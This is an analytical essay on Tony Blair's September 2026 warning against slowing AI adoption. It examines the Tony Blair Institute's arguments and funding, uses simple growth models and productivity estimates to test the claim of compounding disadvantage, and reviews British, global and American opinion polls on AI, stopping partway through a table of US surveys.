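# Tony Blair's September 2026 warning against slowing AI adoption, and the evidence for it

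## What Blair and his institute said

On 21 September 2026 Tony Blair, Britain's prime minister from 1997 to 2007, and his policy institute warned governments not to give in to a growing public backlash against artificial intelligence. They argued that countries that slow the adoption of AI could end up poorer and less secure. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) made the case in a news release and two policy papers, one on rebuilding government around AI and one on testing AI systems. The warning came during a public dispute over whether the leading AI companies should build more powerful models more slowly, but it was mostly about adopting AI rather than developing it.

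Koopman (2026) reported in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*, an article for the London business newspaper City AM, that TBI wanted governments to set up a much bigger system of independent testing and to overhaul the state so that it makes greater use of AI. TBI did not want governments to leave AI companies unchecked. In the remarks Koopman quoted, Blair was criticising politicians who see that voters are worried and conclude that it is safest to hold back, not asking the companies to hurry. TBI warned leaders in Britain and the United States that "doing less" may have large long-term downsides of its own.

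Blair founded the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) in 2016. The Asian Development Bank's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* describes it as a not-for-profit organisation that advises political leaders on strategy, policy and delivery, with technology involved in all three. TBI is therefore both a think tank and a consultancy, and it often addresses its papers to the kind of people it advises. Its February 2026 release, *Low and middle income countries should treat AI as public infrastructure*, mentions work with more than 40 political leaders.

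Blair and the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) were advising governments to adopt AI well before September 2026. *Governing in the Age of AI* (Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by TBI and the AI company Faculty, proposed a new model of the state with technology as its driving force. In a January 2026 release, *AI isolationism "would be a mistake"* (Tony Blair Institute, 2026), Blair argued that countries which deploy AI widely and bargain well for their place in the world will keep their sovereignty. These earlier papers mostly treated governments' lack of a plan as the obstacle to adoption, but by the summer of 2026 TBI was writing about voters as the obstacle.

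### The word "techlash"

"Techlash" combines "technology" and "backlash". It appears to date from 2013, when Adrian Wooldridge used it in The Economist to predict that the public would turn on Silicon Valley's billionaires much as it had turned on bankers. The complaint then was about companies and their owners, including their market power, tax bills and handling of personal data, and not necessarily about technology itself. When Oxford Dictionaries shortlisted "techlash" for its word of the year in 2018, its editors still defined it as a reaction against large technology companies.

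*Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership*, a commentary the Tony Blair Institute published on 15 July 2026, uses "AI techlash" differently, to mean the condition of many advanced economies in which fear of AI outweighs optimism about it. This definition is based on mood, so it covers a family that blames a data centre for its electricity bill, an illustrator who has lost commissions, and a researcher who expects a future model to escape human control. These people want different things from government, and some of them use AI every day.

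By the end of the commentary, TBI has moved to a second account of the techlash, describing it as a signal that governments have yet to show they can manage the change rather than as a rejection of technology. This account is more convenient for TBI, which advises governments on how to manage change. It may also be at least partly right, since TBI points to low trust in government, failing public services and the rising cost of living as conditions that came before the fear of AI. But it is a hypothesis about why people are worried, and some voters might simply be afraid of losing their jobs to machines.

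### The July commentary and the September papers

The July commentary contains most of the reasoning behind the September warning. TBI opens by claiming that governments that miss this moment will fall behind, and that the disadvantages will compound. It then describes the pressure on governments. In February 2026 hundreds of people joined the March Against the Machines in London, up from the few dozen the same organisers had gathered a year earlier. Polls that TBI cites show that worry about AI is more common than optimism in the large Western economies, and that trust is much higher in India, Nigeria and China.

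TBI's main complaint in the commentary is that politicians then turn to blunt, visible measures. Its chief example is the data-centre moratorium, a temporary official halt on approving or connecting the large computer halls that run AI. TBI mentions limits on new grid connections around Dublin, a proposal by US legislators for a national halt, and restrictions in a growing number of American localities. It argues that such measures calm things for a while but leave the underlying problem unsolved and give an economic advantage to countries that govern the transition better.

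TBI cites nuclear power as a precedent. It argues that after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, public anxiety and hasty political decisions contributed to decades of stagnation, and many countries lost a source of cheap, clean energy. TBI adds that AI has not had an equivalent moment.

That last remark has an implication TBI does not pursue. If nuclear power stagnated because reactors failed and the public became afraid, then the accidents were part of the cause, and anyone who wants AI to spread has a strong interest in preventing the first AI accident. A supporter of stricter limits on AI could use the nuclear example just as well as Blair can. TBI's call for more testing fits this reading better than its complaint about anxious politicians does.

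The commentary recommends that, instead of imposing moratoriums, governments treat AI as a national priority, build institutions able to govern it, and start with small, visible improvements to public services. TBI also wants a programme to help workers through the transition, an energy strategy that plans for data centres, and targeted rules on issues such as fraud and children's online safety. It calls these "yes, and" interventions, meaning that the government says yes to the technology and adds a measure to address a particular worry.

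TBI calls the scale and timing of AI's effects on work uncertain, but it expects that if governments stick to the status quo for now, unemployment will probably rise, wealth will become more concentrated and income-tax revenue will fall. It tells leaders not to understate how much energy data centres use or oversell AI in public services, where old computer systems and scattered data limit the pace of change. TBI urges leaders to resist the backlash, but it shares one of the public's largest fears, the loss of jobs, and disagrees only about the remedy. Its whole case depends on its judgement that a country that holds back will suffer the disruption anyway and miss the gains.

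TBI built on this in September with a news release and two papers. The release states the warning in its title, "Intensifying concerns about AI safety must not stop governments keeping pace with this revolution". The papers contain the proposals, and TBI's index of publications, *Shaping policy & debate*, has a one-line summary of each. "Leading in the Age of AI: How to Build an AI-Enabled State" is about a new model of government in which a stronger centre drives technological change across departments. "AI-Assurance Ecosystems: Building the Infrastructure to Enable Confident Adoption of Safe AI" is about the testing, auditing and certification that would let a hospital or a bank judge whether to trust a system. With the word "adoption" in that title, TBI presents testing as a way to get AI used, while many of the people who call for testing see it as a way to decide whether a model should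 reach the market at all.

Blair's own words reached the public mainly through the press. Koopman quoted him as writing that leaders should stop asking whether AI is good or bad, because it is "simply the thing: the defining technological reality of our age". Blair also wrote that governments could not "protect themselves from AI by ignoring it", and that countries that failed to absorb earlier technological shifts had suffered "profound and compounding disadvantage". Koopman did not name the document, but it was most likely Blair's foreword to the paper on the AI-enabled state. Harding (2026), *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair*, which The National published at 12:01 a.m. London time on the same Monday, included the phrase about disadvantage too. Its subject, the use of AI in intelligence work and policy decisions, fits a paper about the machinery of the state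 far better than one about product testing. Koopman attributed the phrase "doing less" to TBI rather than to Blair, and linked to the institute's news release.

The quoted sentences make a weaker claim than the headline. In them, Blair argues against ignoring AI, which hardly anyone proposes as a way to protect a country from it. A government could impose a moratorium, ban AI in schools or require licences for new models while paying close attention to the technology. Blair's argument applies to these restrictions only if restricting AI now would have the same effect as failing to absorb steam or electricity did in the past. That is a claim about history and economics, which needs more support than a slogan.

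### The fortnight before the warning

Earlier in September, before TBI published, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, resigned and accused developers of "gambling with our lives". Koopman said the resignation set off a new wave of concern. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, then backed calls to "pace" development at the frontier, meaning to govern how fast companies build models more capable than any that exist.

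The weekend before Blair's warning, Jensen Huang said forecasts that AI will wipe out humanity before the end of the decade were "not grounded in science". Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train and run their models. He wanted developers to go as fast as they could without giving up safety.

None of these people is neutral. Nvidia sells more chips when its customers race. Amodei and Altman run two of the leading companies, and a leader may lose less from a general slowdown than a challenger would. Still, a call for restraint is harder to dismiss as the panic of an uninformed public when it comes from people who would have to slow down themselves. Some of the pressure to slow down in September came from inside the companies, which doesn't fit well with an account that attributes it to anxious voters and the politicians who follow them.

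The British government's response to the month's events did not clearly support either side. Two days after Blair's warning, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI, as Koopman reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026). By 30 November, Burnham was warning that AI development could outpace human control, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A minister could hold that view and still follow all the advice in TBI's two papers, because Burnham was talking about how powerful the next models will be and Blair was talking about who uses AI.

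### Three things that "slowing AI" can mean

The debate keeps running together three activities that different people carry out and that governments would slow by different means.

Adoption is the use of existing AI by firms, public bodies and individuals. For example, a hospital might draft discharge letters with a language model, or a tax office might use one to sort its post. Adoption happens through a great many separate decisions. A government can slow it by forbidding particular uses, writing cautious rules for public purchasing, or failing to act.

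Moratoriums apply to the building of data centres, which requires land, cooling, planning permission and, above all, electricity. The burden falls on the place where a data centre is built, while the people who use it may live on another continent.

Frontier development means building models more capable than any that exist. A handful of companies do it, most of them in the United States and China. The dispute between Amodei, Altman and Huang was only about frontier development.

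Adopting AI, developing models and building data centres can each proceed without the others. A clinic in Dublin can use a model that runs on computers in Sweden, so a halt on grid connections around Dublin does not by itself stop the clinic from using AI. Anthropic could stop training larger models and keep selling the ones it has. A country could build many data centres while its civil service still works on paper. But there are important links between the three. The same data centres train and run models, so a serious shortage of capacity would raise the price of both using and developing AI. Users' fees help finance the next model, and better models give more organisations a reason to adopt AI. How much slowing one activity would slow the others is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a small country that closes one region to new data centres and a superpower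 that closes its whole territory to them.

Blair's September warning was a defence of AI adoption. The titles of both papers are about using and trusting AI, and the harm he described falls on countries that fail to absorb a technology that others may well have invented. In its July commentary, TBI also defended building data centres and treated moratoriums as the leading example of a bad response. The link between adoption and data-centre building is the weakest part of the case as TBI presents it. TBI lists slower innovation, fragmented AI ecosystems and lost competitiveness as the risks of a moratorium, but it does not show that places with fewer data centres use less AI.

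TBI's publications give conflicting advice on frontier development. In the February release on poorer countries, TBI said that the United States and China are racing at the frontier, while low- and middle-income countries are in a position to lead on adoption. In January, TBI told governments that sovereignty over AI does not require self-sufficiency, and offered them a framework called "Control, Steer, Depend" for identifying their own strengths. "Build the Roads, Not the Engine", a paper TBI lists, advises middle powers to invest in the open tools and standards that turn other people's models into useful applications. In effect, all three advise countries to leave the frontier to others. Yet in the July commentary, TBI wrote that "leadership at the frontier will be necessary to protect national interests". Very few countries could act on that, and a reader in Washington would take it as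 an argument against any pause.

TBI makes a stronger claim in the same commentary, that frontier development "will continue regardless of national policy choices". This is close to true for most governments, since a minister in London or Nairobi has little power over what a company in California trains next. It is much less obviously true of the United States, because several of the leading companies are subject to American law. The claim also covers only what individual countries can stop and leaves out what several of them might do by agreement. The events of September weakened it further. Now that the heads of two leading companies support pacing, continued acceleration starts to look like a choice that people could make differently.

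Blair's main point does not depend on the claim, though. If the companies did slow down, the models already on sale would still be there, most organisations would still have made little use of them, and a government would still have to decide whether to use them in its hospitals and tax offices. If adoption brings the gains that TBI expects, it will bring them with or without a frontier pause. Someone could therefore agree with Coxon about the next generation of models and with Blair about the current one.

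### Who pays for the institute

TBI's largest known backer is Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle. Lighthouse Reports and the New Statesman reported in a joint investigation in September 2025 that Ellison's foundation gave TBI $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and had since pledged another $218 million. Over those years TBI grew from about 200 staff to nearly 1,000. It also earns money by advising governments, including Saudi Arabia's.

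Oracle has a direct interest in what TBI recommends. It sells databases and cloud computing to governments and supplies data-centre capacity to AI companies, including OpenAI. When Blair interviewed Ellison at a summit in Dubai in February 2025, Ellison urged governments to combine their scattered national data so that AI models could use it. A government that followed TBI's advice to redesign its data and services around AI would need to buy a lot of what Oracle sells. TBI says its donors do not direct its policy work.

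In February 2026, Britain's finance ministry, the Treasury, brought in TBI and major technology companies to advise on using AI in public services to increase efficiency and productivity. Campaigners quoted in the Guardian's *Treasury Enlists Blair Think Tank to Advise on AI Integration* (2026) compared the arrangement to "inviting in foxes to consult on the future of the henhouse". They accused the large technology firms of a conflict of interest, because the firms would be helping to shape decisions from which they stood to profit. The accusation applies less directly to TBI, through its funding from Ellison.

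Ellison's funding gives readers good reason to look hardest at the places where TBI's conclusions favour Oracle's revenue. One is its opposition to data-centre moratoriums, which is also where the July commentary offers the least support for its conclusion. The call for independent testing raises less concern, since it would put costs on companies that sell AI and has backers who don't depend on Ellison's money. But the funding cannot show that the September warning is wrong, because whether late adopters of a technology end up poorer doesn't depend on who funds TBI.

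## The argument and the economic models behind it

Blair and TBI's case in the July commentary and the September remarks can be written as a formal argument with five premises, though they have not set it out that way.

1. AI is a general-purpose technology: like electricity, it spreads through the economy and changes how people do many kinds of work.
2. No single country can stop it.
3. Countries that adopt it late fall behind, and the gap compounds over time.
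4. Public pressure leads governments to restrict AI, and the restrictions slow adoption.
5. Governments can meet the public's concerns by governing better instead.

TBI concludes that leaders should resist the pressure and adopt AI with confidence.

Most of the argument is empirical. Evidence could show whether AI spreads the way electricity did, whether late adopters fall behind permanently, and whether restrictions slow adoption, though some of that evidence won't exist for decades. The claim about better government is partly a judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as meeting a concern. A worker who loses a job and gets a well-run retraining course may feel that the government has dealt with the problem, or may feel robbed. IPPR (2026), a centre-left British think tank, also warned ministers about a techlash, but its remedy was to share the money through a sovereign AI fund.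 If IPPR is right about what people want, a government could manage AI very competently and still face a backlash.

The argument also assumes, though TBI doesn't say so, that the income a country gains from faster adoption is worth more than whatever the restrictions would have protected. No economic model can settle whether it is. A country might knowingly accept being slightly poorer to keep AI out of its primary schools without having miscalculated.

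### "It will happen anyway"

The Tony Blair Institute wrote in July that "individual countries cannot stop this transition." Blair had gone further in an essay that May, writing that there was "no point in debating" whether the AI revolution was good or bad. Walsh (2026), in *Shoehorning AI into politics is the worst idea imaginable*, quoted and attacked that line, replying that people who will feel the effects of a change should think about it. A charitable reader could take Blair to mean only that leaders should ask how to use AI rather than whether to have it.

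Blair made the same argument about globalisation in 2005, when he told the Labour party conference, "You might as well debate whether autumn should follow summer." In *Why does Labour assume AI is good?*, Burley recalls thinking then that the line would later hurt Blair. By Burley's account, voters later demanded the debate Blair had ruled out, and free trade, free movement of people and membership of "superstates" turned out not to be inevitable.

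Burley is right that the comparison with the seasons fails. Globalisation consisted largely of decisions about tariffs, treaties and visas, and governments later reversed some of them. But his examples prove less than he suggests. Britain could vote to leave the European Union, but no British vote could have stopped China from becoming a manufacturing power, and British factory towns would have faced the competition anyway. In his next sentence in 2005, Blair said that they weren't debating globalisation in China and India. That is a different argument from the comparison with the seasons, because it concerns what a country loses to competitors by staying out.

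With AI, "it will happen anyway" can mean that companies elsewhere will keep building better models, that every country will feel the effects, or that every country will end up using AI whatever its government decides. Most governments cannot stop foreign companies, and their countries will feel the effects. But a government can slow adoption in its own country, and Blair must believe this, or he would have no reason to warn against it. Adoption already varies widely between countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that more than half of working-age people use AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, compared with less than a tenth in many lower-income economies.

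The defensible version of the claim is that the world will change and each country can choose how to respond, which makes that choice worth debating.

Countries acting together could do more to slow frontier AI development than one country could alone, but an agreement would work less well for adoption. The frontier companies are few and mostly American or Chinese, so those two governments could together restrain most of the work. If each keeps going mainly because it expects the other to, then neither being able to stop the race alone is a reason to seek an agreement. Such an agreement might still fail, because each side would need a way to check that the other wasn't cheating. An agreement to slow adoption would be far harder to enforce, since it would have to bind millions of firms, many of which can download a model and run it themselves. It would also achieve less, because a country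 that holds back from using AI gives up the extra output even if its neighbours hold back too, although it would then lose fewer customers to them.

### What a three-year delay would cost

A simple example shows the difference between a delay that is only expensive and one whose cost compounds. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and each would grow by 1.0% a year without AI. AI raises annual growth by 0.5 percentage points for ten years, after which growth returns to 1.0% but the gain in output remains. One country starts adopting AI now and the other starts three years later.

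At the end of year 3 the early country's economy is about 1.5% larger, because (1.015 ÷ 1.010)³ is roughly 1.015. The gap stays at 1.5% through year 10, while both countries grow at the faster rate. Then the early country slows down while the late one has three more years of faster growth, and by the end of year 13 they are level. The late country's yearly shortfalls are roughly 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.5% in the first three years, 1.5% in each of the next seven, and 1.0% and 0.5% as the gap closes. They add up to about 15% of one year's output, or eight weeks of national income. That is a large loss, but it stops growing once the two economies are level.

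If the growth gap is instead permanent, it would produce a "compounding disadvantage". With one country growing at 1.5% a year and the other at 1.0%, the early country's economy would be about 13% larger after 25 years and about 28% larger after 50.

However long AI's boost lasts, the gap compounds only if starting late stops a country from ever reaching the leader's growth rate. This is a much stronger claim than that delay reduces a country's output. If AI raised growth by 0.5 points forever in every country that adopted it, the late country would still get the boost from year 4 onwards, and it would stay 1.5% behind without falling any further back.

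A few mechanisms could make it true. AI might speed up invention itself, and the inventions might stay with the firms that made them. Skilled people and investment might cluster where the first AI companies settled. The countries that control AI might refuse to sell it to the rest. But these mechanisms mostly benefit countries that build or own AI, and most of the countries Blair is advising will do neither. Lack of practice is the mechanism that best fits a warning about adoption. A civil service that never learned to use the tools of 2026 may be worse at using those of 2030, and may also put off adopting them. This is plausible, but TBI would need to show that the handicap lasts, and its commentary only asserts that history shows this.

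There is a standard way to model a country that imports its AI. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) describes one version, in which A is how effective AI is in that country and F is how effective it is at the global frontier:

dA/dt = ρ × T × (F − A)

Here ρ is the speed at which the technology spreads, and T is the country's openness to trade and investment or its capacity to absorb new technology. The further behind a country is, the faster it improves. If the frontier improves by 10% a year and the country closes the gap at a rate of 20% a year, it settles at about two-thirds of the frontier level. If restrictions halved its catch-up rate, it would settle at about half. In both cases its AI would then improve by 10% a year, like everyone else's.

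This is worse for a slow country than the three-year delay, because a country that always absorbs technology slowly stays behind permanently. But the proportional gap between it and the leader doesn't keep growing unless the country is cut off completely. Growth economists have found that income gaps between countries have both widened and narrowed in the past. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites work by Lant Pritchett on how countries' incomes diverged in the transition to modern growth, and work by Michael Kremer and colleagues on how they have converged in recent decades.

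The Tony Blair Institute itself has argued that latecomers can have an advantage. *Delivering AI Impact* tells low- and middle-income countries that they have fewer entrenched systems to unwind and can therefore "leapfrog" slower-moving countries. This is compatible with Blair's warning if what matters is being early to AI, even for countries that were late to computers. But if those countries can leapfrog with AI, missing one technological revolution doesn't condemn a country to missing the next, and the disadvantage compounds less than Blair suggests.

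### The case for waiting

If the loss from a delay is finite, the delay might be worth it. A health service that waits can see which note-taking tools record symptoms that patients don't have when hospitals in other countries use them. It can also buy later, when the same quality of AI costs less. Some mistakes are also hard to undo. If a benefits agency replaces its experienced caseworkers with software that does the job badly, it can cancel the software, but the caseworkers will already have left. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". It is greatest when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is on its way.

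In the example above, a three-year delay in all adoption costs about 15% of a year's output. The delay would roughly break even if it removed a one-in-ten chance of a harm worth one and a half years' output, or an even chance of a harm worth 30% of a year's output. Drafting letters with a language model seems unlikely to do that much damage, but AI that runs a power grid more plausibly could. So the case for waiting is decent for particular uses but poor for AI adoption as a whole.

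The falling-price argument is weaker than it looks, because most organisations rent AI by the month and so get each price cut without having to wait for it. The argument applies better to a government about to spend billions on its own data centres.

Supporters of fast adoption can also reply that no one can learn from others' mistakes unless someone goes first, and that much of the learning is local. A hospital in Leeds can't find out from Singapore how well a tool will work with its own patient records. Better models are always a few months away, so anyone who waits for them in 2026 will have an equally good reason to wait in 2027. In the meantime, the people the tool would have helped go without it.

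I think this reply succeeds against a government that does nothing and hopes things become clearer, but it is weaker against one that spends the time running trials. Someone who favours waiting could accept most of the small first steps that TBI recommends. They would disagree with its next step, redesigning government processes and institutions around AI, because reversing a redesign is much harder than cancelling a subscription.

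### How economists estimate the gains

The 0.5 points in the example is invented, but it falls within the range of published estimates. Most of those estimates start from the product of three numbers: the share of work tasks that AI can speed up, the saving on those tasks, and the share of firms that will use AI for them within ten years. If AI can help with 40% of tasks, saves 30% on each, and 40% of firms adopt it, productivity rises by 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4, which is 4.8% over the decade or a little under 0.5 points a year.

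Small changes to the inputs make a big difference to estimates of AI's effect on productivity. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel separately used the same framework for the United States, and their results differed by a factor of about ten. Their results are for total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compares the inputs they used.

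| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Resulting share of all tasks | 4.6% | 30% |
| Saving on labour costs in those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

(Multiplying the shares by the savings gives 1.2% and 12%. The final figures are lower because labour makes up only a little over half of total costs.)

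Nearly all of the gap between the two sides comes from how much work they expect firms to find it profitable to give to AI within a decade, where their estimates differ by a factor of more than six. They largely agree on how useful AI is to a worker who uses it. Acemoglu took his 23% from a study of computer vision, where a firm may have to pay for a custom system before it saves anything. A rented language model has much lower fixed costs, so 23% looks too low for today's AI. But Aghion and Bunel's 30% of all tasks would require a great many firms to reorganise their work.

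Later estimates mostly fall between these two. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American total factor productivity growth. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025), a review of the research, estimated a gain of 0.3 to 0.7 points for the United States and up to 50% less for the other G7 countries.

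These figures may already be out of date. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), which extended the OECD's estimates to the rest of the G7, judged which tasks AI could speed up from what language models could do in 2023, with or without extra software built on top. Models can do far more now, which should raise the share of tasks, but firms won't necessarily adopt AI any faster. The multiplication also captures only savings on work that people already do. Filippucci and colleagues note that other economists expect accelerating growth if AI comes to surpass people at all cognitive tasks. The case for compounding disadvantage would be strongest in that scenario, which the estimates above don't cover.

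### Fast and slow adopters

Filippucci and colleagues come closest to testing Blair's claim, because they estimate what the same countries would gain at different speeds of adoption. In their slow scenario AI spreads among firms as fast as electricity did, in the medium one as fast as computers and the internet did, and in the fast one as fast as mobile phones did. They count a firm as an adopter only if it uses AI in its core business, not just for occasional help with emails. Across the G7, they estimate that AI would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the slow scenario, 0.5 to 1.0 in the medium one and 0.8 to 1.3 in the fast one.

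The slow scenario assumes less capable AI than the other two, as well as slower adoption, so adoption explains only part of the three- to fourfold difference between the slow and fast scenarios. The medium and fast scenarios assume the same capabilities and differ by about 0.3 percentage points a year, or roughly 3% of output after ten years. That is a substantial gain, given that labour productivity in the G7 grew by an average of only 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to OECD figures quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026).

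There is decent support for the claim that slower adoption leaves a country poorer than it would otherwise have been, but much less for the claim that the loss compounds. The estimates don't extend beyond ten years. Filippucci and colleagues also assume that AI spreads along an S-shaped curve, which flattens as the technology approaches saturation. If slow countries eventually reach the same level of use as fast ones, most of the gap should close.

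Much of the difference between countries comes from what their economies produce. The sectors most open to AI, such as finance, software and professional services, make up about a quarter of the American economy and 23% of the British one, but only around 15% in Germany, Italy and Japan. Filippucci and colleagues expect German firms to adopt AI about as widely as American ones, but by their method each extra adopter adds less in an economy with more manufacturing. Politicians can do little to change a country's mix of industries by opposing the techlash.

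The IMF researchers, Cerutti and colleagues, modelled the global economy, scaling AI's productivity boost in each region by how much of the region's work AI can affect and how well prepared the region is. In their optimistic case, AI raised American output by 5.4% after ten years and low-income countries' output by 2.7%. In their cautious case, the gains were 1.8% and 0.9%. When the researchers assumed that export restrictions and shortages of advanced chips would halve the productivity boost in poorer countries, the American gain was more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparation narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

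The IMF's scenarios give Blair only limited support. The countries that are readiest for AI pull ahead, but no country in the scenarios holds back because its voters are afraid. Poor countries gain less because more of their people do farm and manual work and because they have weaker digital infrastructure and skills. The IMF's index of preparedness also includes regulation and ethics, alongside infrastructure, skills and innovation, so by that measure some kinds of regulation make a country more ready for AI.

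Other research reaches similar conclusions. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), another OECD paper, found that poorer countries risk benefiting less from AI because they have fewer knowledge-intensive services, and listed poor infrastructure, low skills and a lack of finance among the barriers. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, used data on 16 industries in 56 economies and concluded that generative AI will probably widen income gaps between countries in the near term. In August 2026 the World Bank called on developing countries to adopt AI tools to improve governance, according to Digital Journal's *World Bank warns developing countries to embrace AI or be left behind* (2026).

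"Left behind" and "poorer" are ambiguous. In the IMF and OECD estimates, slow adopters gain less than fast ones but are still richer than they would have been without AI. Cerutti and colleagues cite a less optimistic model from 2022, in which robots replace unskilled workers and output in developing countries may fall. *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD paper, estimates that AI will raise annual growth in real income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country, and finds that countries slow to adopt AI can gain from cheaper imports. For example, if AI lowered a British design firm's costs, an Italian manufacturer that buys its work could benefit without using AI. How much it benefits depends on whether the British firm cuts its prices or keeps the savings as profit.

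None of these estimates includes the effect of public hostility on adoption, and studies of actual use suggest that other factors matter a great deal. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compared national adoption rates in three datasets and found that they largely follow income and the share of white-collar jobs. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) studied workers in 35 European countries and found that the main divide was between countries where people use digital tools heavily at work and countries where they don't. Training also made a difference. These are correlations, and they don't rule out an additional effect of public hostility. But if they reflect what holds adoption back, a government that wants more of it should probably start with computers and training courses.

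## What opinion surveys show about hostility to AI

The economic models leave out public hostility, but TBI's warning depends on there being a backlash that governments could give in to. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 found a lot of worry about AI in rich countries, most of all in the United States. They offer much less evidence that worried people want hospitals and offices to stop using AI, which is the kind of slowdown Blair warned against.

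### British polling

In its July commentary, the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) cites its own polling, in which 45% of UK adults saw AI as a risk to society and 16% saw it as an opportunity. TBI and the polling company Ipsos also polled 3,727 UK adults in 2025 about AI and the economy. According to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*, 38% saw AI mainly as an economic risk and 20% as an opportunity. The Independent's *Starmer's AI push at risk from public scepticism, think tank warns* reported 39% rather than 38%.

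The two polls used different questions, so they can't show whether British opinion of AI got worse. In both, about twice as many people or more saw AI as a risk than as an opportunity, but they were not a majority, because about four in ten people chose neither answer. Some of those who chose neither may think AI is both.

The Independent reported that distrust of AI's outputs was the greatest barrier to using AI in the 2025 poll, with 38% naming it as the main obstacle. It also reported that more than half had not used AI in the past year. Distrust of outputs is a complaint about quality, so someone who gave up on a chatbot because it invented legal cases may return once it stops doing so. People who think AI will damage society may not want it to improve at all.

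In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two UK research bodies, 72% of British adults also said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. This result fits TBI's proposals for testing and certification at least as well as it fits a call for bans.

### Trust in AI around the world

TBI contrasts Western pessimism about AI with attitudes in emerging economies, reporting that 76% of people in India, 79% in Nigeria and 68% in China trust AI. These figures match those in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The study put trust at 42% in Britain and 41% in the United States.

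About 1,000 people in each country answered the survey online between November 2024 and January 2025. Each person read about AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare, or AI in hiring and promotion, and said how willing they were to trust it. Anyone who answered "somewhat willing" or higher counted as trusting AI, which is a lower bar than TBI's wording suggests.

A bigger problem is that the online panels seem to have reached the educated and connected part of each country. In India 87% of respondents had a degree, as did 78% in Nigeria and 76% in China, compared with 50% in Britain. In both India and Nigeria, 92% of respondents used AI at least every few months. That is hard to reconcile with the International AI Safety Report's estimate that less than a tenth of working-age people use AI in many lower-income economies.

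Education alone can't explain the gap, though. Across the whole study, 52% of graduates and 39% of non-graduates were willing to trust AI. With that difference, if graduates made up 10% of the Indian sample instead of 87%, India's trust figure would fall by about ten points, to 66%, still far above Britain's. Income may matter more, since 69% of people who placed themselves in a high income group trusted AI, compared with 32% of those in a low one.

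A survey that used a different method also found little worry in India. Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, interviewed Indians face to face as part of a 25-country survey. Only 19% of Indians and 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 50% of Americans, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI's Global Impact*. South Korea is rich, so wealth doesn't automatically produce worry. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* notes that the most sceptical countries tend to be English-speaking, while the optimistic ones have less in common.

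The newest global survey, by Gallup and Microsoft, also found more optimism than fear. Diego-Rosell (2026) reported results from 37 countries in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*. Chalfant (2026) noted in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of them, all except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Egypt's result is a reason for caution about the trust rankings, because 71% of the Egyptians surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues were willing to trust AI, the third-highest share of the 47 countries. The two surveys were more than a year apart and asked different questions, which may explain some of the contrast, but 82% of the Egyptians in the Gillespie survey were also graduates.

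*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta ranked near the top for worry in the Gallup survey. But negative feelings did not outweigh positive ones in any of these countries. TBI defines the techlash as fear outweighing optimism, so whether Britain has one depends on the poll. More British people choose risk when asked to choose between risk and opportunity, but when Gallup asked about a range of feelings, the balance was positive.

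Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found excitement and nervousness about AI almost equally common worldwide, often in the same people. Nervousness was more common in Europe and North America, and excitement in Asia and Latin America. In the advanced economies that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, 64% of people were at least moderately worried about AI and 61% were at least moderately optimistic.

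### The United States

The American evidence is better, because several pollsters there recruit their respondents at random. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data, compares five such surveys. It leaves out opt-in polls, which anyone can sign up for and which can be badly wrong. One opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

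The table gives results from the five pollsters. Those from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania come from an earlier round of the survey that Roser included.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 9% gave the positive answer |
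| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| Annenberg | February–March | 1,330 | 42% negative, 17% positive, 32% equally both |
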